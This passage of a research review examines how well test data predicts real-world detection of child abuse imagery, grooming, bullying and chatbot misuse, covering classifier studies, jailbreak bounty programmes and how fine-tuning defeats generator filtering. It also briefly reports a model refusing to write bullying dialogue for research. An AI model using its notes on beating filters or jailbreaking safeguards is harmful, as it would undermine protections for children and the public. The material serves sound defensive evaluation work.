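The tests behind the table differed, so the steady improvement it shows may not all be real progress. NuDetective and Macedo and colleagues' method were tested on the whole set and had trained on none of it. Ernesto and colleagues trained their final model on part of the set and tested it on the rest. Deepfake detectors improved sharply when researchers retrained them on the collection they were tested on, and the same effect probably explains some of the lead that Ernesto and colleagues' model has.

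Coelho and colleagues' room model has the highest recall, but it also flagged about 60% of the harmless images. Some of the older figures are inconsistent. On the full set, Macedo and colleagues' recall and precision imply an accuracy of about 75%, not the reported 79.8%, and NuDetective's imply about 73%, not the reported 57.4%. The numbers may come from different subsets or definitions.

### Training on abuse images or combining nudity and age

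Commercial classifiers trained on confirmed abuse images and those that combine a nudity model with an age model tend to miss different things. François and colleagues write that the combined systems miss abuse imagery when the child's face is not visible or the nudity is not explicit. They argue that a classifier trained on real abuse imagery can detect a broader range of signs. They give no figures, but other researchers have measured both weaknesses.

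Evidence on how well detectors recognise children comes from lawful pictures. For *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Creţu and colleagues, 2025), two researchers labelled 10,000 web images of people, including drawings and statues, and agreed that 1,675 showed a child. Amazon's age estimator, which relies on faces, found only 64.1% of these. It missed some children whose faces were hidden or only partly visible.

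In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) later tried the same estimator on a collection in which every picture had a detectable face, and it found 86.1% of the images with children. The two collections differ in other ways, but the visibility of faces probably explains much of the gap.

Nudity detectors have limits too. Gutfeter and colleagues built one that looks for intimate body parts. In one category of sexually explicit hotline images, more than 12% showed none of those parts, while about 9% of the neutral images showed at least one.

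Requiring both models to respond compounds their misses. If the errors are independent, the recall of the combination is the product of the two:

combined recall = nudity recall × age recall

If a nudity model finds 90% of abuse images, an age model finds 80%, and their errors are independent, both will flag 72% of the images. Macedo and colleagues' combination of the two kinds of model had a recall of 64.6% on RCPD, so it missed about a third of the abuse images.

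#### The same network trained on different material

Gutfeter and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on what training with real material adds. They trained the same type of neural network on either hotline images or a mix of adult pornography and everyday photographs. The networks were trained to recognise sexually explicit images regardless of the age of the people in them, so a separate age estimator would be needed to identify children.

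| Training data | Accuracy on hotline images | Accuracy on adult pornography test |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline images | 89.6% | 74.5% |
| Adult pornography and everyday photographs | 71.0% | 79.4% |

About 64% of the hotline test images were explicit, so a program that labelled every image explicit would have scored within seven percentage points of the network trained on lawful pictures. But that network did better on the lawful test, so a developer without access to the hotline would have picked it, with no sign that it did poorly on the hotline images.

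These results do not prove that real material is always better for training. The network trained on hotline images had the advantage of being tested on images from the same collection. Gutfeter and colleagues also suspect that the two collections define sexual content differently, since many frames from adult films are not explicit when viewed alone. This difference in definition, a form of concept shift, may explain part of the loss.

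Developers also can't safely publish models trained on abuse images, because someone could reconstruct the images from them. They can publish models trained only on proxy tasks, so outside researchers can examine them. Ernesto and colleagues point out that with these models, police can also see which clue led to a flag.

A classifier trained on abuse images can also perform poorly on kinds of images that are rare or missing in its training collection. Of the people marked in the hotline images, 45% were girls and 3% were boys, so a good overall score could hide poor performance on boys. The network trained only on hotline images also flagged some everyday photographs of people eating. Adding ordinary pictures to its training data fixed this.

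Developers can combine the two approaches, as Ernesto and colleagues did. Their system achieved 87.5% recall in cross-validation, compared with 64.6% for Macedo and colleagues' nudity-plus-age system. This suggests that a little real training data can help a lot, but the newer system also used better and more varied proxy models, so the real data doesn't account for all of the improvement.

Nobody appears to have published a test comparing a commercial classifier trained on confirmed CSAM with a commercial system that combines nudity detection and age estimation, using the same abuse images for both. Ernesto and colleagues cite accuracies of 88%, 92.7% and 93.1% from three other research teams, but each team used its own data.

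#### What buyers can find out

According to François and colleagues, fewer than five commercial classifiers are built to detect uncatalogued CSAM. Safer, made by the American non-profit Thorn, and Google's Content Safety API account for the great majority of the outside products that platforms say they use.

Buyers can seldom find out how well detection products work, so François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation (a British hotline) run a closed evaluation server. It would hold a verified test set, run developers' models on it, and return scores broken down by type of content, demographic group and whether an image was AI-generated. Buyers could compare the results because every model would be tested on the same set.

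A server would need money and staff. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that police can legally test detectors but may lack the budget or technical skill. Hotlines are plausible hosts because they can give other organisations limited, secure access to CSAM for building detection tools. The host would also have to limit how often a developer could submit a model. Otherwise developers could gradually tune their models to the hidden images, as entrants in the Deepfake Detection Challenge could tune theirs to the public leaderboard.

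### A child wearing glasses

Kale and colleagues report that the law seldom lets developers of image generators test directly whether a model can produce CSAM, so developers either test lawful substitutes or skip such tests.

Creţu and colleagues used a substitute to study one proposed safeguard, removing pictures of children from a generator's training data in the hope that the model then can't combine children with sexual content. They tested whether a model trained this way could produce "a child wearing glasses". Glasses stood in for sexual content because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is as a child, and because they raise no ethical problem.

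The researchers first compared more than 20 ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best method found 93.9% of the images with children in one dataset but wrongly flagged 35.0% of the images without children. They used it to filter two public datasets, leaving an estimated 9,800 images of children in one and about 519,000 in the other. They then trained image generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions and asked people to judge the pictures each generator made.

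Their measure of security was the number of attempts an attacker would need. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P(success) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success (r = 20%), for example, 14 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Filtering made the task harder, but the attacker still needed at most 12 attempts for a high probability of success. Filtering had a clearer effect on apparent age, with the children looking about 14 or 15 on average, compared with 7 or 8 when the generator had trained on unfiltered data. Further training on pictures of children removed most of the protection.

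Creţu and colleagues used a second substitute to examine a perfect filter, one that removes every target image from a generator's training data. They chose a Pokémon character that first appeared after the generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 had been trained, so the training data could not have included it. The generator could not draw the character from a prompt. After further training on pictures of the character, the generator drew it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

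#### What carries over to CSAM

Some of these findings do not depend on the glasses. A filter that leaves thousands of child images in a dataset will leave them there regardless of what an attacker wants to generate. The Pokémon test also suggests that filtering alone can't protect a model that users can train further.

The figure of 12 attempts may not apply to CSAM. Glasses change a small part of a face, while sexual content can change the whole picture, so the real combination might be harder to generate. The test would then make the safeguard look weaker than it is, or stronger if the real combination were easier. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check this, because they would have to generate CSAM. Their test also covers only pictures with faces, and they point out that real abuse images may not show a face.

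Kale and colleagues ran a similar experiment without pictures of children. They trained generators on separate pictures of blonde people and of people wearing glasses. The generators could then produce blonde people wearing glasses, although the training pictures included no examples. This supports the general claim that generators can combine separate concepts. But blonde hair and glasses are small, common changes to a portrait, so the experiment gives little evidence about how hard other combinations would be.

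### Checking a substitute against real cases

Researchers have had at least one chance to compare a lawful substitute with real cases. People customise image generators with small add-on files called LoRAs, and offenders make and trade LoRAs specialised for child sexual abuse material. Platforms want to identify these files without using them to generate images.

In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) developed a method that feeds random noise through the customised generator and records its internal activity without producing an image. They compared this with a simpler classifier that uses only the numbers in the file.

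The two methods were almost equal in the lawful test, which used public add-ons and required separating adult content from innocuous content. The noise method had an AUC of 0.924 and the simpler one 0.920. Authorised organisations then gave the researchers access to CSAM-specialised add-ons for three generators (18, 34 and 74 add-ons respectively). The noise method identified every one, while the simpler method's AUC was between 0.68 and 0.87.

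Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute the gap to the small number of real examples, since the simpler method has many inputs and needs more data to learn from. The gap may therefore come from the scarcity of CSAM add-ons rather than anything distinctive about them. The perfect score is also uncertain with so few examples, because finding 18 out of 18 is compatible with a true recall of 82%.

False alarms are also hard to count. The noise method flagged up to about 4% of the other add-ons as specialised for CSAM, but some of the flagged adult-content files might have been trained on abuse images, which would mean they were mislabelled and the classifier was correct to flag them.

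The UK AI Security Institute has since tested a different way of reading the files, with apparent age as the substitute. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) trained harmless add-ons on faces of children, young people and adults. Their classifier told the three groups apart with an AUC of 0.993.

The researchers worked only with lawful material, so nobody knows whether the method would find real CSAM add-ons. A simpler weight-reading classifier failed earlier, which is a reason for caution, although the two methods use different features. Platforms also need to detect more than age, because a classifier that recognised age perfectly would still flag an add-on that a parent had made from ordinary family photographs.

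## Do role-played, decoy and machine-written conversations match real abuse between people?

Grooming and bullying happen mostly in private messages, so researchers rarely have real conversations to test classifiers on. Instead they use chats between offenders and adults posing as children, quarrels acted out by pupils, and dialogues written by language models. Ideally, testers would compare a classifier's recall on each of these with its recall on messages sent to real victims. Most studies compare only the conversations themselves, which shows where a classifier is likely to go wrong but not by how much.

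### Offenders talking to decoys

Much research on detecting grooming uses a dataset from PAN 2012, a workshop that ran a competition in identifying sexual predators. The dataset's grooming chats come from Perverted-Justice, a group whose volunteers posed as children. For contrast, the organisers added sexual conversations between adults on Omegle, a site that paired strangers, and logs from Internet Relay Chat, an older chat system.

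Only the decoy, who was collecting evidence, had agreed to the exchange. Perverted-Justice posted the logs online after the offender's conviction, so researchers can get them easily.

The dataset could mislead even if decoys behaved exactly like children. All the grooming chats come from one group's volunteers and all the harmless ones come from elsewhere, so a detector can score well by recognising the volunteers' habits. The harmless chats also don't represent the many ordinary conversations a platform for young people would carry, such as those between teenagers or between a child and a football coach.

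*Implications of Using Internet Sting Corpora to Approximate Underage Victims* (Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz, 2021) compared which grooming tactics came up in 20 Perverted-Justice chats, 20 chats between offenders and real victims, and 20 between offenders and undercover police officers. American police agencies supplied the victims' and officers' chats.

| | Decoys | Real victims | Police officers |
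|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in lines | 1,425 | 523 | 257 |
| Somebody acknowledges the age difference | 95% | 35% | 90% |
| Questions about sexual history | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| Questions about what the child would be willing to do | 85% | 55% | 25% |
| Talk of phone calls | 75% | 55% | 25% |
| Personal compliments | 100% | 65% | 83% |
| Handing control to the other person | 100% | 75% | 70% |

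A test on decoys could overstate how well a detector would work on real victims' chats. For example, a crude detector that flagged every chat in which somebody acknowledged the age gap would catch 95% of the decoys' chats but 35% of the victims'. Decoys and officers bring up the age gap because a court needs proof that the offender knew about it. Victims had often already met the offender, and both sides seemed aware of the gap without discussing it.

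Decoys also got offenders to be more explicit. When an offender used a euphemism, decoys and officers would pretend not to understand and ask what it meant. Ringenberg, in *The DVL in the Details*, notes that neither group may initiate contact, and similar limits discourage them from raising sex or a meeting first, so they have to coax the offender into doing so. With real victims, the offender did most of the prompting. Decoy chats would probably be too easy a test for a detector that relies on explicit sexual language.

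The evidence on pace is less clear. Psychologists had expected stings to be shorter and faster than real grooming, because the decoy wants a quick arrest. The officers' chats were short, but many of their transcripts were incomplete. The decoys' chats were, on average, nearly three times as long as the victims'. Lengths varied enormously within each group, and a few very long chats probably raised the victims' average of 523 lines well above the length of most of their chats. A detector that needs several hundred lines to flag grooming could therefore do well on decoys' chats but warn too late for many children.

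Some of what offenders write to decoys is a reaction to the sting. Decoys and officers sometimes said they had lied about their age in their profile and were really younger, which never happened in the victims' chats. This seemed to make offenders suspicious, and they would ask questions to check who they were talking to. *Are you a cop?* (Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz, 2024), by the same team, examines why topics that arouse suspicion in a chat with an officer do not do so with a real victim. A detector could easily learn to treat an offender's suspicion as a sign of grooming, although it is partly a sign that the other person is a decoy.

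#### Threats that decoy chats lack

Chiang and Grant, in *Online grooming*, identified 14 kinds of rhetorical move in seven Perverted-Justice decoy chats. They later studied one offender's conversations with real children and found two forceful moves that the decoy chats lacked, overt persuasion and extortion, in which the offender threatens to circulate a child's pictures unless the child complies. Schneevogt, Chiang and Grant (2018), in *Do Perverted Justice chat logs contain examples of Overt Persuasion*, searched 622 Perverted-Justice chats to check whether seven had been too few. They found that overtly persuasive language was rare and found no extortion.

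Ringenberg and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference in coercion between their three groups. The two results can both be right, because the coercion category included milder pressure than extortion, and 20 chats per group are too few to detect any but a large difference. The evidence of extortion against real children in this comparison comes from a single offender, so it can't show how common extortion is.

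The gap is to be expected, though, because an offender needs pictures to threaten somebody with. Ringenberg and colleagues noticed that real victims were more likely to send images, while decoys and officers asked questions about the request or made excuses such as a broken camera. Even a large test set of decoy chats therefore can't measure whether a detector catches extortion.

Decoys can also make a detector look worse than it is. Virginia Tech's *PJ vs IGDD Datasets* compares the Perverted-Justice logs with Instagram conversations that young people donated. The decoys wrote much like the offenders and very differently from real teenagers. A detector that relies on the contrast between an adult's writing style and a child's would have little to detect in a decoy chat, because adults wrote both sides.

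None of these comparisons tested a detector on both kinds of chat, so they don't measure the loss of recall. The victims' chats also came from cases with convicted offenders, and unreported grooming may look different.

### Pupils acting out a quarrel

Role-play lets researchers collect conversations between real young people without waiting for anyone to be bullied. In a widely used Italian dataset from 2018, pre-teen pupils with assigned roles acted out four situations in WhatsApp groups. In one, a shy boy invites his classmates to his ballet show, and in another, a top student has told a teacher that classmates brought cigarettes to school. The other two involve extra homework after a parent intervened and an awkward dancing video that has spread online.

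French researchers collected a similar set through a role-playing game. In a Belgian experiment, 200 adolescents aged 14 to 18 used a closed social network built for the study. Each received a fictitious person's account and joined a group of six: one bully, one victim, two people helping the bully and two defending the victim. The researchers wrote the post that started each quarrel.

Conversations in which pupils role-play bullying contain real slang, typing errors and interruptions. But bullying usually involves repetition and a real imbalance of power, and a supervised session has neither. A pupil playing the victim knows that the scene will end and that the insults are part of the exercise. The players may also hold back in front of adults, or go further than they would in real life because they have permission. *BullyBench* (2025) criticises existing youth datasets for relying on scripted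 role-play that lacks conversational realism. Its own data came from adolescents aged 15 and 16 who worked with the researchers on the design, which should make the language more realistic, though the abuse is still acted.

The Italian set is also small and narrow. It has 10 conversations with 2,192 messages, and the ballet scenario accounts for almost half of them. Researchers often train a classifier on nine conversations and test it on the tenth. Each scenario appears in at least two conversations, so the training data always includes another quarrel on the same subject. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the classifier would work on quarrels about a new subject.

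Harmful messages are far more common in role-play than in real conversations. Human experts labelled 30% of the pupils' role-played messages harmful, while 0.5% of the donated Instagram messages in Lu and colleagues' test were harassment.

Adding the simulated Belgian posts to real training data improved the classifiers, which suggests that role-played and real bullying share some language that is useful for detection. This improvement doesn't establish that a classifier's score on simulated posts predicts its score on real ones.

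Any such comparison also needs a control, because real collections differ from one another too. Classifiers trained on posts from one platform generally do worse on posts from another. If a classifier's score drops 15 points between role-play and real Instagram messages, a tester should compare that drop with the drop between two real platforms before attributing it to the role-play.

### Dialogues from language models

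A language model can produce a bullying conversation in seconds, with a role attached to every message. In *Synthetic vs. Gold* (Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues, 2025), a classifier trained only on synthetic conversations was 75.8% accurate on human messages, compared with 81.5% for one trained on human conversations.

A program that flagged nothing would have scored 69.7%. The classifier trained on human messages beat that score by about 12 points, and the one trained on synthetic messages beat it by only 6. According to a footnote, accuracy on synthetic data was over 90%, so a developer who had only synthetic conversations would have had no warning of the lower score on human ones.

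The "gold" messages in this comparison come from the Italian role-play, translated into English, and the later studies by the same group use them too. All three papers therefore measure how far machine-written bullying differs from acted bullying, rather than from real bullying.

#### Training and test sources crossed

Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2025), in *SynBullying*, had GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3 each write 40 conversations based on the four Italian scenarios. They then trained classifiers on one source and tested them on another. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low:

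F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on how common abuse is in the test set, so recall and the false positive rate are easier to compare. Approximate values follow from the published figures:

recall = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1) × share of harmful messages)

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Accuracy | Recall (approx.) | False positive rate (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
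| Role-play | Role-play | 68.2% | 80.7% | 68% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | Role-play | 49.0% | 53.7% | 73% | 55% |
| Grok-2 | Role-play | 50.5% | 57.7% | 71% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 | Role-play | 53.4% | 71.9% | 53% | 20% |
| Role-play | GPT-4o | 37.9% | 68.4% | 28% | 10% |
| Role-play | Grok-2 | 75.7% | 74.8% | 73% | 23% |
| Role-play | Llama 3.3 | 61.7% | 71.5% | 59% | 21% |

The estimates for role-play assume that the researchers used the human labels for that data. *SynBullying* gives no result for a classifier both trained and tested on synthetic conversations, which is one of the four usual combinations of training and test data. The figure of over 90% in *Synthetic vs. Gold* suggests that the missing result would be the highest of the four.

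The last three rows matter most for a tester. They show results for the classifier trained on role-play, which catches about 68% of harmful messages in other role-play. Its recall would appear to be 28% if the tester had only GPT-4o's conversations, and 73% if the tester had only Grok's. The choice of model that writes the test set can therefore change a classifier's apparent recall by 45 points.

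Even the classifier in the best row would perform poorly on a real platform. If 0.5% of messages were harassment and it kept its recall of 68% and false positive rate of 14%, only about one in 40 of its flags would be correct.

#### Polite bullies and exaggerated ones

The three models wrote very different bullying from the same instructions, which asked for profanity and strong language. The models sometimes refused, so the researchers repeated the request until they had enough conversations. The dataset may still contain little severe abuse, because a model can comply with the request and write something mild.

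In *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026), three academics read 99 excerpts of about 20 messages each without knowing which were synthetic. The table combines their judgements with automatic measurements from *SynBullying*.

| Source | Messages that a toxicity classifier flagged | Swear words per 100 tokens (roughly, words) | Excerpts containing bullying, by majority vote | Realism as a teenage exchange, out of 5 |
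|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 19.2% | 0.78 | 100% | 4.38 |
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 0.03 | 67% | 4.11 |
| Llama 3.3 | 15.4% | 0.26 | 100% | 4.36 |
| Grok-2 | 39.8% | 1.36 | 100% | 4.04 |

GPT-4o used about one swear word for every 26 in the role-play, and the judges saw no bullying in a third of its excerpts. Kazemi and colleagues attribute this to its safety training. Grok, by contrast, wrote twice as many toxic messages as the pupils. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, so anyone who generates a test set needs to repeat these measurements.

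The classifier's true recall on the GPT-4o messages could be higher than 28%, because GPT-4o labelled all the synthetic messages, including its own. When Kazemi and colleagues had it label the role-play as a check, it marked 797 messages as harmful, and human experts disagreed about 249 of these. GPT-4o may have applied the harmful label just as readily to its own mild dialogues, so some of the messages the classifier "missed" may not be ones a human would call abuse.

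Llama's conversations looked most like the pupils' on most measures, but they too were simpler than human ones. Kazemi and colleagues sorted messages by their function in the conversation. In the role-play, 25% of messages from the victim's supporters were apologies or defences, compared with 81% in Llama's conversations and 99% in Grok's. Pupils playing supporters also gave orders, made accusations and joked. Jokes made up 5% of their messages but almost none of the models'. A classifier could separate the two sides far more easily in a synthetic quarrel than in a human one, where the victim's supporters may be as rude as the bully.

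The timing of toxicity also differed. In the role-play, it was high at the start, peaked again in the middle and then declined, while in Grok's conversations it tended to move in the opposite direction. This difference matters little for a classifier that reads one message at a time, but a system meant to warn moderators before a quarrel gets worse would be tested on the wrong pattern.

Readers can't be relied on to notice these faults. When the judges rated how plausibly the speakers behaved for their roles, Grok's bullies, victims and supporters scored 4.71 out of 5 and the pupils' scored 4.51. The excerpts named each speaker's role, and a model that writes every bully as a stereotype may fit that label better than a twelve-year-old does. The judges were also adults, who may not know what teenagers' private chats look like.

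No result in these three papers shows how well a classifier tested on synthetic conversations would do on real bullying. A tester could estimate this by adding the performance lost from synthetic text to role-play and from role-play to donated messages, but the sum might be wrong. For example, Grok's exaggeration could offset the restraint of pupils under supervision.

### Tests that look for particular mistakes

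Some hand-written test sets are not meant to resemble real traffic. HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English messages from 2021, contains 29 tests for hate speech classifiers. Eighteen cover kinds of hate, such as threats, slurs and insults with altered spelling. The other eleven contain hard negatives, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it. Many messages come from templates with a slot for the group concerned, so a tester can check whether a classifier detects hate against Muslims and against disabled people equally well.

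It is hard to isolate the cause of a classifier's error on real posts, because a single post may combine sarcasm, a misspelling and a slur. HateCheck usually changes one feature of a message at a time. If a classifier flags "I hate women" but not the same sentence with a digit in place of a letter, the altered spelling almost certainly caused the error.

The overall HateCheck score has little meaning, because its designers decided how many messages each test would contain. Suppose a classifier catches all hate with ordinary spelling and none with altered spelling. Its recall would be 98% on a platform where 2% of the hate uses altered spelling, and 60% on one where 40% does. Its HateCheck results would be the same for both. A platform would need a sample of its own posts to find out how much of its hate uses altered spelling.

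As with most stand-ins, failures are more informative than successes, because a classifier that can't handle a plain example of negation will probably fail on real examples too.

Kazemi and colleagues propose a similar use for their synthetic conversations. They suggest using Grok's to test a moderation system against very aggressive abuse, and GPT-4o's to find abuse that a classifier trained on human messages misses. The second use would need human labels first, because a polite message that the classifier passes is a miss only if people agree that it is abusive.

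## Do prompts written by testers predict how a filter handles real misuse of chatbots?

Chatbot companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Many also run misuse classifiers, or filters, that check users' messages, the chatbot's answers or both. Testing a filter requires both harmful and harmless requests. Staff, contractors or another language model usually write the harmful ones, often from a list of prohibited topics. They also write jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past the safeguards.

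Unlike most testers of misuse classifiers, a chatbot company has access to the real conversations its filter is meant to screen. It can run the filter on millions of them and count how many it flags. But it doesn't know which conversations are misuse, and there may be hardly any examples of the most serious kinds.

### Early filters on real messages

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* describes a filter that OpenAI built for text going into and out of its models. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained versions of the filter on different data and tested each on the same real messages from OpenAI's services. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which average a filter's precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score close to zero for rare kinds of content.

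| Content | Trained on public data | Synthetic examples added | Real messages also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hateful | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The public examples were mostly short texts from sources such as Wikipedia and Twitter, while real messages were much longer and often contained worked examples for the model to imitate. One version of the filter rated text containing "#" as hateful, probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets. Adding 100,000 unlabeled real messages to the training data raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281, which suggests that part of the problem was the unfamiliar form of the messages.

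The synthetic column is weaker evidence against synthetic data than it looks, because the researchers designed many of those examples to fix particular faults, such as flagging any mention of certain ethnic groups. The self-harm scores are also unreliable. Only 0.09% of a random sample of traffic concerned self-harm, so if the test set of about 5,500 messages was also random, it contained about five such messages.

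In 2022, OpenAI could not share its real test messages for privacy and legal reasons. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) published 10,166 messages that people had sent to a demonstration of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, and labelled about 7% of them toxic. They tested existing filters, including OpenAI's and Perspective, a Google tool for moderating online comments. They also trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on different data.

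| Filter | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 11.7% | 84.3% |
| Perspective | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| HateBERT | 77.3% | 6.3% |
| ToxDectRoBERTa | 22.4% | 75.9% |
| RoBERTa trained on six older datasets | 37.2% | 50.2% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 68.7% | 75.9% |

Perspective's recall was so low partly because of its threshold. The researchers used the recommended threshold of 0.7 in this test. They had also used Perspective to set aside obviously harmless messages, with a threshold of about 0.04, which missed only one of 48 toxic messages in a trial. Perspective's scores therefore contained useful information, but the lower threshold left about 40% of messages for people to check and would be useless for automatic blocking.

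The definition of abuse had also changed. Perspective is designed to detect rude comments likely to drive people out of a discussion, but about a quarter of the toxic messages in ToxicChat were jailbreaks, which can be polite. Adjusting the threshold can't fully correct for this change in definition, known as concept shift.

Developers have since built filters specifically for chatbots, but a filter can still do well on one kind of request and badly on another. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested Meta's LlamaGuard on public collections of prompts and found that it caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. A company that tested it only on plainly harmful requests would not have discovered how many jailbreaks it missed.

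### Prompts from an unfamiliar source

A filter's score can fall sharply even when testers replace one collection of written prompts with another. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The malicious ones included harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a chatbot reads, such as an email. Fomin then trained simple classifiers on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

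In the usual test, where training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the classifier for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one, and the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could score well by recognising where a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. But source recognition can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on datasets containing both kinds of prompt. Removing the 14 features that Fomin had identified as shortcuts hardly changed the AUC, and seven standard methods for improving classifiers' performance on new sources did not close the gap.

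Results on individual datasets vary widely with the tester's choice of prompts. The same method had a recall of 90.8% on AdvBench and 42.8% on HarmBench, two well-known collections of harmful requests. The false positive rate also varied with the choice of harmless examples, from 0.4% on a set of general questions to 17.4% on business emails from the collapsed energy company Enron.

All of this material was public, and none of it was a random sample of a chatbot's traffic. Fomin points out that the loss on real traffic could be larger or smaller. The study still provides a baseline for comparing written prompts with real messages, because it shows that a change of source alone can lower a filter's AUC by eight points or more.

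### False alarms on real traffic, recall on written attacks

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published unusually detailed tests of filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and prohibited topics. Language models used it to write training examples, which software then translated, paraphrased and disguised. Some of the harmless examples came from contractors, but none came from real Claude conversations.

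The researchers tested two main versions. They invited 405 people to attack the first and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on nearly all of the ten set questions. After an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody had found one. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have used it.

The second version covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Together with the model's own training, it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts that the researchers built with techniques absent from the filter's training data. Without the filter, the model blocked 14%. People spent the 3,000 hours attacking a different filter, and had not specifically attacked this one, whose refusal rate was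 low enough to make it usable.

The 5,681 attempts behind the 95% figure also vary less than their number suggests, because they were all disguised versions of ten questions. Human attackers had found it far easier to get answers to some of these questions than to others. The researchers also kept only prompts that worked on a model without safeguards, so the figure doesn't cover clumsy attempts. They chose the filter's thresholds partly based on its results on their jailbreak dataset, which may have raised the figure slightly.

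In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a newer system on real traffic and human attacks. A classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a more accurate classifier. The team ran this system in the background on real traffic for a month, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. This rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.38%, which was a share of conversations, because one conversation can contain many queries.

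Paid attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the new system and found one serious vulnerability. An older system had 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the attackers would have found about four in the new system, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The result also depends on who is attacking. For an intermediate version, nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak that gave answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

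#### What a flag rate can establish

The flag rate on real traffic combines correct flags and false alarms. With r as the share of queries that are misuse:

flag rate = recall × r + false positive rate × (1 − r)

If misuse is very rare, the share of queries a filter flags puts an upper limit on its false positive rate, without anyone having to label the queries. Even if every flag in Anthropic's test was a mistake, the false positive rate was about 0.05%.

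The same flag rate is almost useless for estimating recall. Suppose ten of every ten million queries are real requests for help with a weapon. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the filter flags about 5,000 of those queries. If it missed all ten real requests instead of catching them, the total would fall from 5,000 to 4,990.

Staff could read all 5,000 flagged queries to calculate the filter's precision. To be sure of finding all the misuse the filter missed, they would have to read the other 9,995,000. Sampling can reduce that work, but the sample must still include some real misuse.

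### Severe misuse that almost nobody has seen

Researchers can measure recall on insults or sexual requests with a few thousand labelled messages, as the ToxicChat team did. For weapons work, there may be no real examples to label. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test set for the company's biology and cybersecurity filter contains borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations found by its investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour it has not observed in use. (A system card is a report on a model's safety tests.)

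This test set is closer to real misuse than one made only of prompts written for testing, but a single score for the whole set would depend on how much each source contributed. That score also would not measure the filter's recall on live traffic, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases. The cases its investigators found are likely to overrepresent misuse that existing methods can detect.

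Companies have good reasons to keep such material secret, since a realistic collection of weapons questions with correct answers would itself help someone build a weapon. OpenAI withholds the details of its biological threat scenarios from the public but shares them with selected outside experts. Anthropic gave its paid attackers questions that were safe to share, which may differ from those a real weapons maker would need answered. For sexual content about children, the law also limits what testers can produce or keep.

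Paid attackers may also behave differently from real ones. Sharma and colleagues told their testers how the system worked and, for most of the programme, which answers had met the standard for payment. A novice trying to make a weapon would have neither advantage. But the paid testers had less reason to persist, because they could collect their money once an answer had half the detail an unprotected model would give. A well-funded group might keep going for much longer.

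Their answers were also hard to grade. The automated grader sometimes mistook harmless technical knowledge for dangerous instructions. Even a model without safety training gave answers that counted as harmful to only about 16% of a sample of the attackers' prompts, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of the question to get past the filter. If recall were calculated as though all these prompts were dangerous, many harmless misses would count as failures.

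Recall on single prompts is also weak evidence of whether somebody could complete a dangerous project. Repeated attempts raise the chance of getting past a filter, as they do with image generators. If a filter stops 95% of independent attempts, 20 tries give a 64% chance of at least one success. But a weapons project may need many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues sketch a model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the rate their most successful attacker achieved. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%.

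Neither calculation is realistic, because attempts are not independent. A company may ban an account after repeated flags. A jailbreak that works for one step may also work for the rest, which is why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks.

### Hard cases taken from real conversations

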